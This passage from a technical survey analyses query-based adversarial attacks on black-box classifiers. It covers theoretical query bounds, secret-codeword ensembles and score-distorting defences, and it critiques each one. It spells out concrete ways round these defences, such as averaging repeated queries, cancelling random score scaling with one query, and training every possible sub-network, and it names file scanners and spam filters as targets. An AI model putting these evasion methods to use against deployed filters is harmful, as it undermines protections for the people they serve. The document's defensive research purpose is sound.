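2. Let s be the largest probability, over the unknown classifier, that any one plan works. All the plans together then cover a probability of at most 2^q × s.
3. If the attacker is to succeed with probability 1 − κ, that product has to be at least 1 − κ. Therefore

$$q \geq \log_2 \frac{1 - \kappa}{s}$$

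For example, if each plan works on at most one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries.

Głuch and Urbanke state the result for Euclidean distance and real-valued inputs, but these steps never use the distance, so they also apply to bit flips. The bound is high when training can produce many classifiers with different weak points, which they describe as high entropy of the decision boundary. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on a simple two-dimensional task, they prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples near it.

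The bound guarantees much less when the defender relies on a short secret. If b secret bits select one of 2^b equally likely classifiers and the attacker knows everything else, a plan made for one classifier works on at least that one, so s is at least 1/2^b and the theorem can't guarantee more than b queries. For a secret choice among 12,528 versions, that is fewer than 14. Guaranteeing resistance to 1,000 queries in this way would take at least 1,000 secret bits. With ten classes, each answer can carry as much information as 3.3 yes-or-no answers, so the defender would need over 3,000 bits. If the server also returns confidence scores, each query can reveal much more.

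An actual attack may need far more queries than the bound requires. If each query rules out half of the remaining classifiers, b queries are enough to identify the secret. But if each classifier differs from the others only on a single input of its own, the attacker may have to try a large share of the 2^b possibilities. Drawing a new secret for every query prevents the attacker from narrowing it down, but the attacker can still estimate the average from the answers.

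### Hiding what each network was trained to do

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, build a classifier with a much longer secret. They train M two-class networks, each on its own random split of the original classes into two groups. One network might learn to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. Each class has a secret M-bit codeword that records its group in each split. To classify an input, the ensemble compares the networks' M answers with the codewords and picks the class whose codeword is nearest. It abstains if even that codeword differs from the answers in a fraction r or more of the bits.

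To move an input from one class to another, an attacker has to match the target's codeword. The two codewords already agree on about half of their bits. On the other half, the attacker needs to change the network's answer. Suppose the altered input fails to do so with probability δ. On average, a share δ/2 of the bits will then be wrong, and if this is more than r, the attacker needs luck. The probability of success is at most

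$$e^{-2M(\delta/2 - r)^2}$$

With 500 networks, δ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, this is about 1 in 22,000. The proof does not restrict the kind of change, so it also covers attacks that change a few pixels or bits, provided δ is large enough for them.

That condition is an assumption, and Shi, Hsu and Bishop tested it only for faint changes to every pixel. They made the changes using an ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 network and tried them on 40 random two-class networks. For most pairs of classes, the changes failed often enough to meet the condition, but they worked too often when the target was a frog, perhaps because every network learns to recognise frogs whichever group they are in.

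An averaging attack, which the experiments don't include, would be a harder test. With 500 networks and ten classes, the full secret has 5,000 bits, but each network uses only its own split of the classes into two groups. If a split puts the original class and the target in different groups, there are only 2^8 = 256 ways to assign the other eight classes. The training data and algorithm are public, so an attacker could train all 256 networks and look for a change that fools most of them.

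The proof also requires the attacker to choose every query before seeing any answers. Real attackers adapt, so Shi, Hsu and Bishop ran an attack with ten rounds of queries. It trains a small substitute network on the ensemble's answers, then takes a single gradient step on the substitute. The ensemble did well when it abstained readily, but they counted abstentions as successes for the defender, and the attack is weak.

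### Attackers who see only the scores

Many online services return a confidence score for each class. An attacker can use these scores for a random search, keeping only the changes that reduce the correct class's lead. Several recent defences disrupt this search by distorting the scores.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses two rules for distorting the lead. As the true lead gets smaller, the reported lead falls under the high rule and rises under the low rule. With the paper's settings, a true lead of 3 becomes 3.9 under the high rule or 0.9 under the low one, and a true lead of 2 becomes 3.2 or 1.2. An attacker who has seen 0.9 for an image with a true lead of 3 will therefore reject a better image with a true lead of 2, whichever rule the defence applies to it.

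If the defence chooses between the rules at random, the attacker can expose the randomness by repeating the same query. As soon as two different values appear, the attacker knows the larger comes from the high rule and can follow that value from then on. Fu and colleagues estimate this takes five queries on average when the rules are equally likely, but the correct figure is three, because the first query gives one value and each further query has a one-half chance of giving the other. Their recommended version is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same scores.

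They tested the deterministic version on ImageNet with faint changes to every pixel and at most 2,500 queries. A standard attack left an undefended network with 1.6% accuracy and the defended one with 72.3%. The most effective attack they tried on the defence, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape traps, lowered the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%. But this attack is weak, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1%, and a better one might lower the defended network's accuracy much further.

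Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, run a direct test with an attack that changes only a few pixels. It replaces selected pixels with those of a synthetic image and learns from earlier attempts which pixels matter. The next table compares its success rate on CIFAR-10 with that of a Euclidean attack, both limited to 1,000 queries per image.

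| Defence | Few-pixel attack | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 87.8% |
| Random noise on the input | 82.9% | 24.9% |
| Random noise on the scores | 68.6% | 21.0% |
| Random scaling of the scores | 51.8% | 12.8% |
| Gradient confusion (not random) | 38.6% | 4.2% |

Input noise stopped most of the Euclidean attacks but did not weaken the few-pixel attack, which succeeded slightly more often with the noise than without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Replacing a whole pixel probably changes the scores by more than the noise does, so the attacker can still tell whether a replacement helped. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence called gradient confusion, which distorts the scores in a fixed way that leads the attacker to search in a wrong direction.

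These attackers made no special effort to overcome the randomness. An attacker can average k answers to the same query, which reduces independent noise by a factor of √k but uses k times as many queries. With ten repeats and a limit of 1,000 queries, the attacker can test only 100 different images. Even so, an attack that averaged ten answers fooled one ImageNet network on 36.2% of images protected by random scaling.

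Random scaling has a further weakness, because it multiplies all the scores by the same number, the scale, before turning them into probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the scale times the difference between the original scores. If the correct class leads two rivals by 2 and 5 points, a scale of 0.5 gives logarithms of 1 and 2.5, and a scale of 2 gives 4 and 10. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives 0.4 in both cases. An attacker can cancel the scale this way with a single query, unless rounding hides the smaller probabilities. Javeri and colleagues didn't test this attack.

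None of these experiments used binary features or text, where input noise would have to take a different form, such as random flips, deletions or word replacements. The image results therefore don't transfer directly. But repeating a query works for any kind of input, and is easiest where people expect repeated submissions, as with a file scanner or a spam filter.

Distorting the scores also does nothing against an attacker who ignores them. Fu and colleagues' defence never changes the predicted class, so every input that fooled the classifier before still does. Attacks that use only the predicted class typically need 10,000 queries or more, according to Shi, Hsu and Bishop, and a server could block a user long before that. But an attacker can prepare an image on a separately trained network and submit it once, which no limit on queries can prevent.
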